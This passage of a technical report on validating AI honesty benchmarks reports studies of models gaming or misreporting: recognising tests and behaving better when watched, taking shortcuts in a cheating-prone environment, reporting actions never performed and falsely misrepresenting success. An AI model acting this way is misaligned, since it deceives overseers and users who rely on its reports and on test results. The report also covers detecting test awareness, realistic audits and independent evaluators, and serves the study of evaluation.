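Family differences explain only part of the result. Near-tied models from the same family also swapped ranks more often on low-DIF items than on random subsets, by about 10 points in the four benchmarks, so choosing low-DIF items disturbs close rankings in general. For near-tied models from different families, the increase was a further 6.7 to 18.0 points. Adjusting for ability in another way reduced the differences in the table to between 7.5 and 23.1 points for the same four benchmarks.

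The study is a good reason to give little weight to small gaps on the honesty suite. If the developer's student passes 960 items and a competitor's passes 955, a different but equally reasonable selection of items could reverse the order. The study does not show that teacher-written items favour the teacher's students, because Zheng and Yang grouped models by family, not by teacher, and the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. They also warn that the low-DIF items aren't a better test and that their results are no reason to delete the others.

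Two language models labelled 250 items with high differential item functioning (DIF) and 250 matched controls for ten kinds of content. No kind was reliably more common in either set, which left the high DIF unexplained. But the pattern was not just noise, because 31.5 to 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half of the models were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A developer may likewise find that an item consistently favours the teacher model's students without being able to see why.

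Models sometimes perform differently on an item partly because of which answer is correct. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard. Two versions of Mistral 7B had almost the same total score, but on a task about humorous edits to names, one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. In another pair, whose totals differed by 14 items, removing the estimated effect of which answer was correct moved the two models hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. Items grouped more strongly by correct answer when the researchers scored the option's letter than when they scored its full text.

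A teacher could create DIF of this kind by accident. If the honest answer to most of the teacher's yes-or-no items is "no", and its students have learned to lean towards "no", the items will favour those students whatever the items are about. To guard against this, the developer can write each question in two versions, one with "yes" as the honest answer and one with "no", and count a pass only when the student gets both right.

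### What safety benchmarks measure

DIF analysis assumes that the anchors and the studied items measure the same property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives reason to doubt this when a suite mixes several kinds of alignment. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item-response models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 usable items and up to 192 language models. A single "safety" factor explained 47% of the differences between models across the benchmarks. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context.

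Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model could raise its average on the harm benchmarks by refusing more often. Matching students on a general safety score would largely match them on how often they refuse. An honesty item could then appear to favour the more truthful group even if it measured honesty perfectly.

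The same error is possible within honesty. Suppose the anchors are all about judging users' plans, while the teacher's dialogues mainly taught its students to admit their own mistakes. These students would do better than other models with the same anchor score on every item about their own mistakes, and the analysis would flag those items. But the students really would be more honest in that respect, and the choice of anchors would be at fault. To avoid this, the developer needs anchors from each row of its blueprint and should repeat the analysis for each row.

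Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried to catch models that behave differently under test. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. A statistic for improbable patterns of answers flagged at least 80% of the cases in which the instruction affected only some items, with a false alarm rate of 10%. It flagged only 35% when the instruction affected every item, because a model that is cautious throughout the test resembles one that is normally cautious. Comparing a model's result with its earlier result caught most of the remaining cases. A change that affects every answer can be detected only by comparison with something outside the test, and the same is true of an advantage on every item of a suite.

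Safety items also tend to be easy for current models, a difficulty that *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes when it adapts methods from ability tests. If 98% of the other teachers' students and 99% of this teacher's pass an item at the same anchor score, the ETS index is about 1.65, above the cut-off for a large effect. The gap is only one percentage point, which with 120 students in each group means two or three failures against one. The index correctly reflects that the odds of failure are about half as high for this teacher's students, but the groups are too small to establish such a difference. The honesty suite has a pass rate of 96%, so it probably contains hundreds of items like this.

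### Too few models, and too alike

Training the 240 students in the bakery example would be expensive. A developer could train fewer and count several checkpoints from each training run as separate students, but the index would be less precise if those checkpoints tended to pass or fail together. Suppose each group of 120 students consists of ten checkpoints from each of 12 training runs, and results from the same run have a correlation of 0.8. Each group then provides about as much information as 15 independent students. The standard error of the index rises from 0.71 to about 2.0, so an index of 2.58 could easily be due to chance. Asking one student the same question ten times has the same drawback. Zheng and Yang reduced the problem by keeping only one model per developer and family when they compared rankings.

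Estimates of some item properties are particularly unreliable when there are few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models at random into two halves and estimated each item's discrimination in both. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half. On a second benchmark, the figure was 38%. Adding assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. With a few dozen students, the developer would do better to assume that all items discriminate equally, or to test only for uniform DIF, than to trust a separate estimate for every item.

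Standard item-response methods usually assume that test-takers' levels follow a bell curve. Language models may fall into clusters, such as models with heavy safety training and models with none. According to Zheng and Yang's summary, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang et al., 2026) found that the usual methods can be unreliable when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a bell curve. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure doesn't assume a bell curve, which is a good reason to begin with it, but it still needs enough students in each score band.

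Changing the wording of an item can also change its properties. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated versions of two ability benchmarks. Items that were hard in one language tended to be hard in the others, with agreement between 0.42 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement on discrimination was only 0.13 to 0.32. The changes were concentrated in particular items rather than spread evenly across a language. So if the developer has people reword its anchors, it should test the new versions rather than assume they work like the old ones.

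### Deciding what to do with a flagged item

A flagged item can still be a good one. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 English and mathematics items for US state tests, then looked for the words behind the predictions. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that had been included in the test's blueprint on purpose. Removing the items would have made the test narrower without making it fairer. Some DIF is also normal in a carefully written test. The item writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias, but about 6% of the items still reached an index of 1 for differences between boys and girls.

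Review of the bakery item should start with the low band, where 20 of this teacher's students passed, compared with 10 of the other teachers' students. People who don't know which teacher trained which student can read all 30 passing replies. They may find that many of this teacher's students said only that the forecast was "ambitious", and that the marking rule accepted this as honest. If so, the developer needs to correct the rule and mark every student's replies again.

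If the replies really are honest, the developer can have someone rewrite the scene without the resignation and give both versions to new students. If the advantage disappears in the new version, it came from the cue, and the new version should replace the old one. If the advantage remains across several rewritten versions, this teacher's students have probably learned to be honest about business plans in particular. The item should then stay in the suite, in the proportion the blueprint sets for business plans, because deleting it would hide a real difference in the students' honesty.

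## Checking whether behaviour on the suite carries over to real use

An item can work the same way for every teacher's students and still be weak evidence of how they behave outside the test. Kane's extrapolation step, from test items to real requests, therefore needs separate evidence.

### Whether familiar writing raises the score

The student may be more honest on the suite than with users because the items resemble its training dialogues more than users' messages do. No published experiment appears to have tested this hypothesis on a teacher's own student. The student may have learned to be candid only in conversations like the teacher's dialogues, or it may take model-written text as a sign that someone is testing it.

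Some evidence shows that models can tell simulated conversations from real ones. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, took the first user message from each of 50 real coding sessions and had a model invent the rest of the user's side and the results of any tools. Copies of the tested model then compared each imitation with the original session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the imitation as more realistic less than 20% of the time, even with the best single method for improving its realism. Models that couldn't tell the difference would choose it about half the time. The models may have recognised the imitations by the invented tool results as much as by the prose.

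Alignment training may make models more alert to such signs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's features, the patterns in its internal activity that correspond to concepts. Features for machine-generated text and for fake or suspicious content became stronger during alignment training. When researchers suppressed the feature for fake content, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more. This supports the idea that artificial scenes can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that scenes written by a model's own teacher have a special effect.

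### How often models recognise tests

Estimates of how often a model recognises a test depend heavily on the method researchers use. They can ask the model whether a conversation is a test, search its reasoning for remarks about being tested, or examine its internal activity. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A developer who counted only these disclosures would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

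The newest figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for recognising a test in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of at least 6 means that internal measurements linked the recognition to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit results up or down.

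Models from other companies recognise tests too. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for this ability. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

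### How recognition changes the measured rate

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognises a test may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Suppose the student recognises 800 of the 1,000 honesty items as tests and passes all 800. Its 40 failures then come from the other 200 items, a failure rate of 20%. If it treats real users as it treats those 200 items, its failure rate in real use will be about 20%, five times the 4% measured on the suite.

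peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found an effect in this direction. In a coding environment that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. Anthropic has also intervened inside another Claude model, according to a passage in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Inhibiting one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random interventions did much less.

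But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared its decisions in evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

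This may help to explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and that it was about behaviour. It also suggests how the honesty suite could underrate the student. If the student takes the hurried manager's question for a test of brevity, it might leave out the failed checks, even though it would mention them to a real manager.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Similar changes did affect how often some other models acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it varied independently.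 A developer therefore can't work out a correction from the recognition rate alone and has to measure how recognising a test affects its own student's behaviour.

### Making model-written scenes more realistic

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to remove signs that a model could use to recognise a test. It distinguished signs that come from the task, such as giving the model unusual authority, from signs that come from the simulation, such as implausible users or inconsistent tool results. Removing the first kind would often change what a scenario tests, so Anthropic concentrated on the second. It rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete background and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if the message looks unrealistic.

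On Claude models, the rewritten seeds and the classifier together produced a median 47.3% reduction in how often a model mentioned being tested. The rewritten seeds alone produced a 21.7% reduction, and the classifier alone produced a 37.2% reduction. These are relative reductions, so a model that mentioned being tested in 20% of audits would now do so in about 10.5%. Anthropic had no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced recognition that models didn't mention.

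Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among routine material. The same could happen if the developer buried two failed checks in a long log. If the student didn't lie about the checks only because it never noticed them, that wouldn't show it was honest, so the developer should record whether the student noticed them.

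Ahlqvist and colleagues went further with a method they call critique refinement. Before each message, the auditor writes four candidates. A copy of the tested model criticises each one, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. After two rounds of this, the four winners compete in a knockout, and the auditor sends the one that remains. The researchers tried this on 149 of Petri's seeds. To measure realism, they again had a copy of the tested model compare audits with real conversations:

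| Tested model | Ordinary audit judged more realistic | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The audits became more convincing but remained easy to tell from real conversations. Measured misbehaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, which the more realistic scenes no longer provoked. In the realistic scenes, the two Claude models more often gave in when a sympathetic user objected once to their assessment, and in long tasks Opus 4.8 also reported actions it had not performed. The models had fewer chances to be dishonest in these ways in the blunter, shorter scenes of the ordinary audits.

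Making the audits of GPT-5.5 more realistic also made them follow their instructions less closely, with the score for this falling from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers traced the drop to GPT-5.5's criticism, which took the scenario's aim into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The method also lets the tested model help write its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model used this to its advantage, but a model could unintentionally steer a scenario away from its own faults.

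They also ran models inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code, so that the background instructions and tools were real. On 24 coding scenarios, this raised the realism rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the three other models were too small to distinguish from chance.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges. In the first of three scenarios, the model's own login fails and a colleague's is accessible. In the second, the file it has to edit is locked. In the third, the user asks questions but never requests a change. Running all three scenarios on three models produced 900 audits.

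They checked realism on 90 of these, which continued ten of the sessions. A judge found the continued sessions more realistic than other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the untouched originals. The continued sessions scored 1.2 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points lower to 1.5 points higher. Audits that the same auditor invented from scratch reached only 29%. In the full set of 900, no model stated outright that it was being tested and five were unsure, a doubt that also appeared in one of the 100 original sessions. A commenter on *Predicting LLM safety before release* observes that real use can also arouse suspicion, for example when a tool fails unexpectedly, so a realistic test doesn't need a recognition rate of zero.

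These figures aren't comparable with those of Ahlqvist and colleagues, who let each tested model judge its own audits. Lim and Neo used DeepSeek V4 Flash as both auditor and judge, and a stronger judge might have detected more. Much of each transcript was real, which makes an invented ending harder to spot. Claude had written the assistant's part of every session, and none of the tested models was a Claude model, so each had to continue work written in another model's style.

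### False confessions

An audit can still mismeasure a model in a realistic conversation if the auditor's questions suggest the fault it is looking for. In Petri audits of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewards people who have helped it, many of the high scores came from conversations where the model divided money between researchers and then agreed with the auditor's hints that it had favoured its allies. The judge took this agreement as evidence of favouritism.

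A controlled experiment shows why such a confession is unreliable. Claude divided $100,000 between two researchers, and some runs included chat logs in which one was polite to the model and the other was rude. The polite researcher received an average of $55,891 without the logs and $54,788 with them, so there was no sign of favouritism. Yet when asked in a follow-up message whether anything other than merit had influenced the decision, Claude usually confessed that it might have. A model rated these confessions 6.37 out of 10 on average. Claude sometimes confessed to favouring the polite researcher after giving more money to the rude one.

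The score rises with the model's readiness to agree with an accusation, which is construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense. In the honesty suite, this could make the score too low or too high. If a judge treats a confession as proof of an earlier lie, it will fail a student that told the truth and then confessed falsely. If the marking rule rewards admitting mistakes, a student that has practised this in thousands of dialogues may pass by admitting mistakes it never made. The developer can test for this by adding scenes in which every check passed and the manager asks what went wrong. An honest student will say that nothing did. Judges should also mark the student's actions against the task record, and never rely on its later account.

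### Rewriting the same items

To test the hypothesis about familiar writing, the developer can draw 200 items at random from the suite and have people who use such assistants at work rewrite them. These writers receive the facts of each scene but not the teacher's text. For instance, they might be told that two checks failed and the manager wants to ship today. They then write what they would really type, and someone else confirms that the facts and the honest answer haven't changed. Human markers score the student's replies to both versions without knowing which is which.

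Suppose the student passes 192 of the originals and 176 of the rewritten items:

| | Passes rewritten item | Fails rewritten item |
|---|---|---|
| Passes original | 172 | 20 |
| Fails original | 4 | 4 |

The pass rate falls from 96% to 88%, a difference of 8 percentage points. Because each original has a matching rewritten item, only the 24 items with different results affect the difference:

standard error = √(20 + 4 − (20 − 4)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.024

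The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.3 to 12.7 points. If the 200 items were variations on 50 scenes, the developer should first average the differences within each scene and then calculate the interval from the 50 averages. Lim and Neo did this with their ten sessions, because audits that continue the same session are not independent.

The result would show that the student's honesty on these scenes depends on how they are presented, and that the teacher's wording makes it look better. It would not show the cause, since the rewritten messages may be vaguer and therefore harder for any model. To check this, the developer can give both versions to a student of another teacher. If that student's pass rate falls by 3 points with a similar standard error, the developer's own student has lost 5 points more. The interval for this difference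 runs from about −1.6 to 11.6, so it could be due to chance. With 800 items and the same rates, the interval would run from 1.7 to 8.3.

Even a clear extra loss could arise because the student recognises the teacher's items as tests, or because it learned to be honest only in conversations that look familiar. The developer can ask a copy of the student which conversations look like tests. If the copy picks out both versions equally often, recognition is a less likely explanation, though a model's answer doesn't reliably show what affected its behaviour.

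The developer can also place the same facts in real transcripts, with the failed checks in the middle of a long session and the manager's question at the end. This changes the length and setting as well as the wording, so it is best run as a separate comparison. A student that passes the rewritten items but fails the embedded ones may be less candid late in a long task, or may have lost track of the failed checks.

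If the pass rates hardly differ and the interval is narrow, the developer can rule out a large effect of wording. It still can't conclude that the student is honest with users, because both versions cover only situations the teacher thought of, and the student may recognise both as tests. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues more generally that validating a measure of realism requires data from real use.

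Developers with many users have data from real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI describes replaying earlier conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would respond. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't do this because the conversations are private. They can use public datasets instead. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset, and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of the sessions.

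That 2% is consistent with a 12% failure rate on the rewritten items, because many real sessions contain no failed check to hide. If one session in ten had one, a student that lied in 12% of those would mislead its user in 1.2% of all sessions. To compare the suite with real use, the developer has to find the real sessions in which checks failed and count how often the student reported the failure.

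## Choosing independent item sources

Most of the checks described so far need items that the teacher did not write, whether as anchors, a second suite or a sample of real sessions. An author is independent to the extent that their errors and omissions don't come from the teacher, or from something that also shaped the teacher. An author's company is a poor guide to independence. A rival's model may have learned from the teacher's outputs, while a doctor employed by the developer who has never read the teacher's dialogues may disagree with the teacher about what patients need to hear.

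An item author that misses more faults overall can still be the better choice if its misses are independent of the teacher's. Suppose a student could have 100 different faults, and the teacher's items miss 20 of them. One candidate author also misses 20, but 15 of these are the same, so its items would catch only five of the faults the teacher misses. Another candidate misses 40, independently of the teacher, so it would miss about eight of the teacher's 20 and catch about 12. The developer should choose the second candidate, even though its suite would be worse on its own.

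The developer can compare candidate sources on known faults, but not on undiscovered ones. It can have each candidate mark the same reported replies that the developer used to check the teacher's marking. It can also ask each candidate for a trial batch of items and count the reported faults that the batch reveals but the teacher's suite missed.

### What each kind of source corrects

| Source | Corrects best | Leaves | Main cost |
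|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Mistaken norms, and omissions in their own field | Habits of their profession, and situations outside it | Expert time |
| Models of other families | The teacher's wording and some of its marking | Mistakes that most models share | Human review |
| Incidents and real transcripts | Omissions and artificial wording | Faults that nobody noticed, and the verdict on each reply | Privacy work, searching and labelling |
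| Tasks with checkable outcomes | Marking | Anything a record can't settle, such as tact | Building a working environment |

Human experts are the best remedy for a mistaken norm, because a consumer lawyer, for example, has reasons for thinking that a buyer should hear about a rebuilt gearbox. But experts are slow and expensive. At the rate Gierl and Lai cite for exam questions, 200 items would cost $300,000 to $500,000, though an honesty scene may need less work than a medical licensing question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes the same trade-off for benchmarks in general, where people are thought to write better items and models write faster but with doubtful quality. An expert who asks a chatbot for a first draft gives up some of the independence the developer is paying for, so the contract should rule this out.

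Models from other families are much cheaper. A run of eight scenarios with five turns each costs an estimated $1 to $2, or at most 25 cents per conversation, according to the documentation for Simula's *SimpleAudit*, a free auditing program. In *BenchBench*, an experiment on ability tests, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models from six companies write questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Depending on the model, 3.5% to 14.1% of the items failed the quality checks. Models usually did only modestly better on items from their own family, although the effect varied with the family and the subject.

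A model's benchmark scores are a weak guide to how well it writes items. Among the few models that both answered and wrote items in Zheng and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between the two skills was about 0.37, far below the 0.87 that Roemmele and Gordon found with older models. The developer should read a sample of each candidate's items before choosing. Programs could check most of the answers in Zheng and colleagues' study, so it provides little evidence about whether models of different families share mistaken norms.

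Real transcripts contain situations that no author would have invented, in users' own words. For example, SimpleAudit's scenario collection includes 1,000 items drawn from Ung.no, a Norwegian website for young people. But a transcript doesn't show which reply would have been honest, and it may contain private details. Recorded incidents are another source, but they over-represent faults that were dramatic or easy to notice. An incident also stops being independent once the developer trains the student on it, which is a natural response to an embarrassing failure.

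The developer can score tasks with checkable outcomes without relying on the teacher's judgment. For example, the developer can give the student a real program in which two of 40 checks fail, ask it to fill in a status form, and have a script compare the form with the log. The log replaces the teacher's answer key, and wrong keys were the largest part of the bias that Yuan and colleagues measured. However, a script can't determine whether tactful silence about a weak business plan is honest, and if the teacher chose the tasks, the test still lacks whatever the teacher left out.

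One item can combine several sources. SimpleAudit's judging instructions for questions about sexual health came from a review by experts at the Norwegian Directorate of Health. Similarly, an honesty item could take its scene from a real session, its facts from a log, and its marking rule from a programmer.

### Why more items from one author don't help

Exam boards have a similar problem when several examiners mark essays, since a pupil's grade depends partly on who marks the paper. Classical test theory combines all sources of error in a score into one term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that generalizability theory divides the error among sources such as raters, items and occasions, and estimates the size of each. The tester can then see whether to add more items or more raters.

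For the honesty suite, the author is one of these sources of error. Imagine that every suitable author wrote an unlimited number of items. The student's pass rate would still vary from author to author. Suppose it averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between authors. Single items vary much more. If a pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, a pass rate of 80% gives a standard deviation of 40 points between items. When the authors are unrelated and write equal numbers of items, the standard error of the student's score is:

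error = √(6² / number of authors + 40² / total number of items)

| Design | From authors | From items | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 author, 1,000 items | 36 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 1 author, 10,000 items | 36 | 0.16 | 6.0 |
| 5 authors, 200 items each | 7.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 authors, 20 items each | 7.2 | 16 | 4.8 |

The two middle columns are variances, and the error is the square root of their sum. Adding 9,000 items from the same author reduces the error by only about a tenth of a point, because it doesn't change the author variance of 36. A hundred items from five authors give a more accurate score than 1,000 from one. A developer that ignored authorship would report its result on 1,000 items from one author as accurate to about 2.5 points either way at the usual 95% level, when the true margin is about 12 points.

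The calculation assumes that the authors' biases are unrelated. If they correlate at r, the part of the variance that comes from k authors becomes:

6² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five authors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance due to differences between authors is 21.6 instead of 7.2, and the error rises from 3.0 to 4.8 points. Adding more authors with this correlation couldn't reduce the error below 4.2 points. Two unrelated authors with 500 items each would have an error of 4.4 points, which is lower than that of the five related authors.

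The developer has to estimate the 6-point standard deviation from its own results, and a few authors give only a rough estimate. With five authors, a measured standard deviation of 6 is compatible with a true value from about 3.6 to 17. The formula treats the authors as a random sample of suitable ones, whose biases tend to cancel. The teacher should not be one of the five, because its items predictably favour its own student.

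Comparing two students on the same items removes the effect of some authors writing harder scenes than others. But an author's scenes may also be harder for one student than for the other, and only adding more authors can correct the resulting error.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a similar effect for judges, using 350,000 judgments of chat replies. He calculated a coefficient from 0 to 1 for how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the systems under test. Testers conventionally want at least 0.8. With one judge, the coefficient can't exceed this value however many questions the benchmark has:

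ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges' disagreement about particular systems)

Anand tested nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, on four sets of questions. When he allowed for the disagreements among all nine, the ceiling was between 0.60 and 0.79 across the four sets. With only the six current models as judges, it was between 0.80 and 0.93. In the nine-judge analysis of one set, AlpacaEval 2, a single judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30.

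Anand also found that open-weight judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so five judges from one company don't amount to five independent judges. But mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed, perhaps because a more varied panel also has more disagreement to average out. Asking one judge to choose between two replies, instead of scoring each separately, raised the ceiling to 0.986. This method would suit comparing two students, but it would not show whether either is honest enough to release. The judge would also need to see each pair in both orders, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first.

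### How much the auditor matters

The 6-point figure in the example is invented, and no published study appears to have estimated the corresponding figure for alignment items. Gautam and colleagues compared the influence of auditors, judges and tested models but kept their scenarios fixed, because estimating the scenarios' influence would have taken many more scenario sets and far more computing than they had available. Their results do show how much depends on the model that turns a scenario into a conversation.

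Gautam and colleagues validated SimpleAudit, a program organisations can use to compare models' safety in a language or sector that has no benchmark. It met their three requirements: it separated safe models from copies with their safety training disabled, its scores depended mainly on the tested model, and repeated runs gave similar scores. With the more reliable auditors and judges, a safe model outscored its copy in 89 to 100% of pairings. For safe models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, but the average of nine runs was within 0.9 points.

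In the earlier results, which pooled safe and disabled models, the tested model clearly had the largest effect on the score. Among safe models alone, the figures on the same scale from 0 to 1 were 0.86 for the tested model, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge. (Each compares one factor with the unexplained variation, so they don't add up to 1.) The choice of auditor can therefore affect the scores nearly as much as the choice of model when every model has had safety training, as when a developer compares several students that have all had honesty training.

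Gautam and colleagues recommend an auditor whose ability matches that of the models under test, because a weak auditor applies too little pressure to bring out failures and a stronger one can erase the differences between safe models' scores. When GPT-5 played the user, it pushed the safe models so hard that their scores all fell into a narrow band. Judges also need a minimum level of ability. Of the failures that GPT-5 considered serious, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or as no failure, compared with about 10% for the two largest local judges.

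Petri met the same requirements on at least one of its 38 default scores, a general rating of how concerning the conversation was. It used about 1.7 times as many tokens as SimpleAudit. For comparisons, Gautam and colleagues prefer a program that sets the scenarios, auditor, judge and number of runs in advance and reports them all with the score.

### Independent testing in practice

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. Each company used alignment tests it had developed itself, so the items did not come from the developer of the tested model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that designing such scenarios involves so many choices that no single team can explore all the useful ideas. The exchange was a good way to find omissions but a weaker check on norms that both companies share. Claude models also acted out many of Anthropic's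 simulated conversations, and a Claude auditor could have treated Claude and GPT models differently.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models, in which outside teams run their own tests using methods they choose. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered scheming, deception and attempts to undermine oversight, among other risks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designs scenarios to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic says the institute has made Petri a major part of this work. The institute's staff decide what to test, but an auditor model writes the conversations, and Petri can use any model as the auditor. Readers who know only that a government institute tested a Claude model therefore can't tell whether another Claude model wrote the conversations. A report on such tests should name the auditor and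 the judge as well as the people who designed the scenarios.

The transfer of Petri to Meridian Labs changed who controls the program, but it did not by itself change the seeds that Anthropic's staff had written or correct any mistakes in them. Control still matters because, as Gautam and colleagues point out, rerunning a comparison with a stronger auditor is a real check only if the tested model's vendor doesn't control the tool. With a neutral owner, outsiders can replace the seeds and the auditor without asking Anthropic.

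More recent agreements place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. The terms cover access and publication but don't specify who writes test items or which model acts them out. METR could use its access to read the training data and write items about what is missing from it, or it could mostly review Anthropic's existing tests.

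OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The best-documented terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, so most of the items come from OpenAI. They may also run some of their own tests on the available models. The announcement doesn't name a model that builds the scenarios for either set of tests. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

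A review like this can find mistaken norms and faulty marking, but writing new items before reading the old ones helps to find omissions. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, models caught fewer faults when they wrote tests after seeing the faulty code, and reading OpenAI's tests first might influence human reviewers in a similar way. Transluce's staff could write a first batch of scenarios from a description of the model's intended use, then compare it with OpenAI's suite.

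Critics think the access is too limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or oversight. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has since used that right to say that OpenAI narrowed the project and that it may be unable to reach a firm conclusion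 as a result.

Financial and social ties also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic (2026), in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, partly because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR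 discloses.

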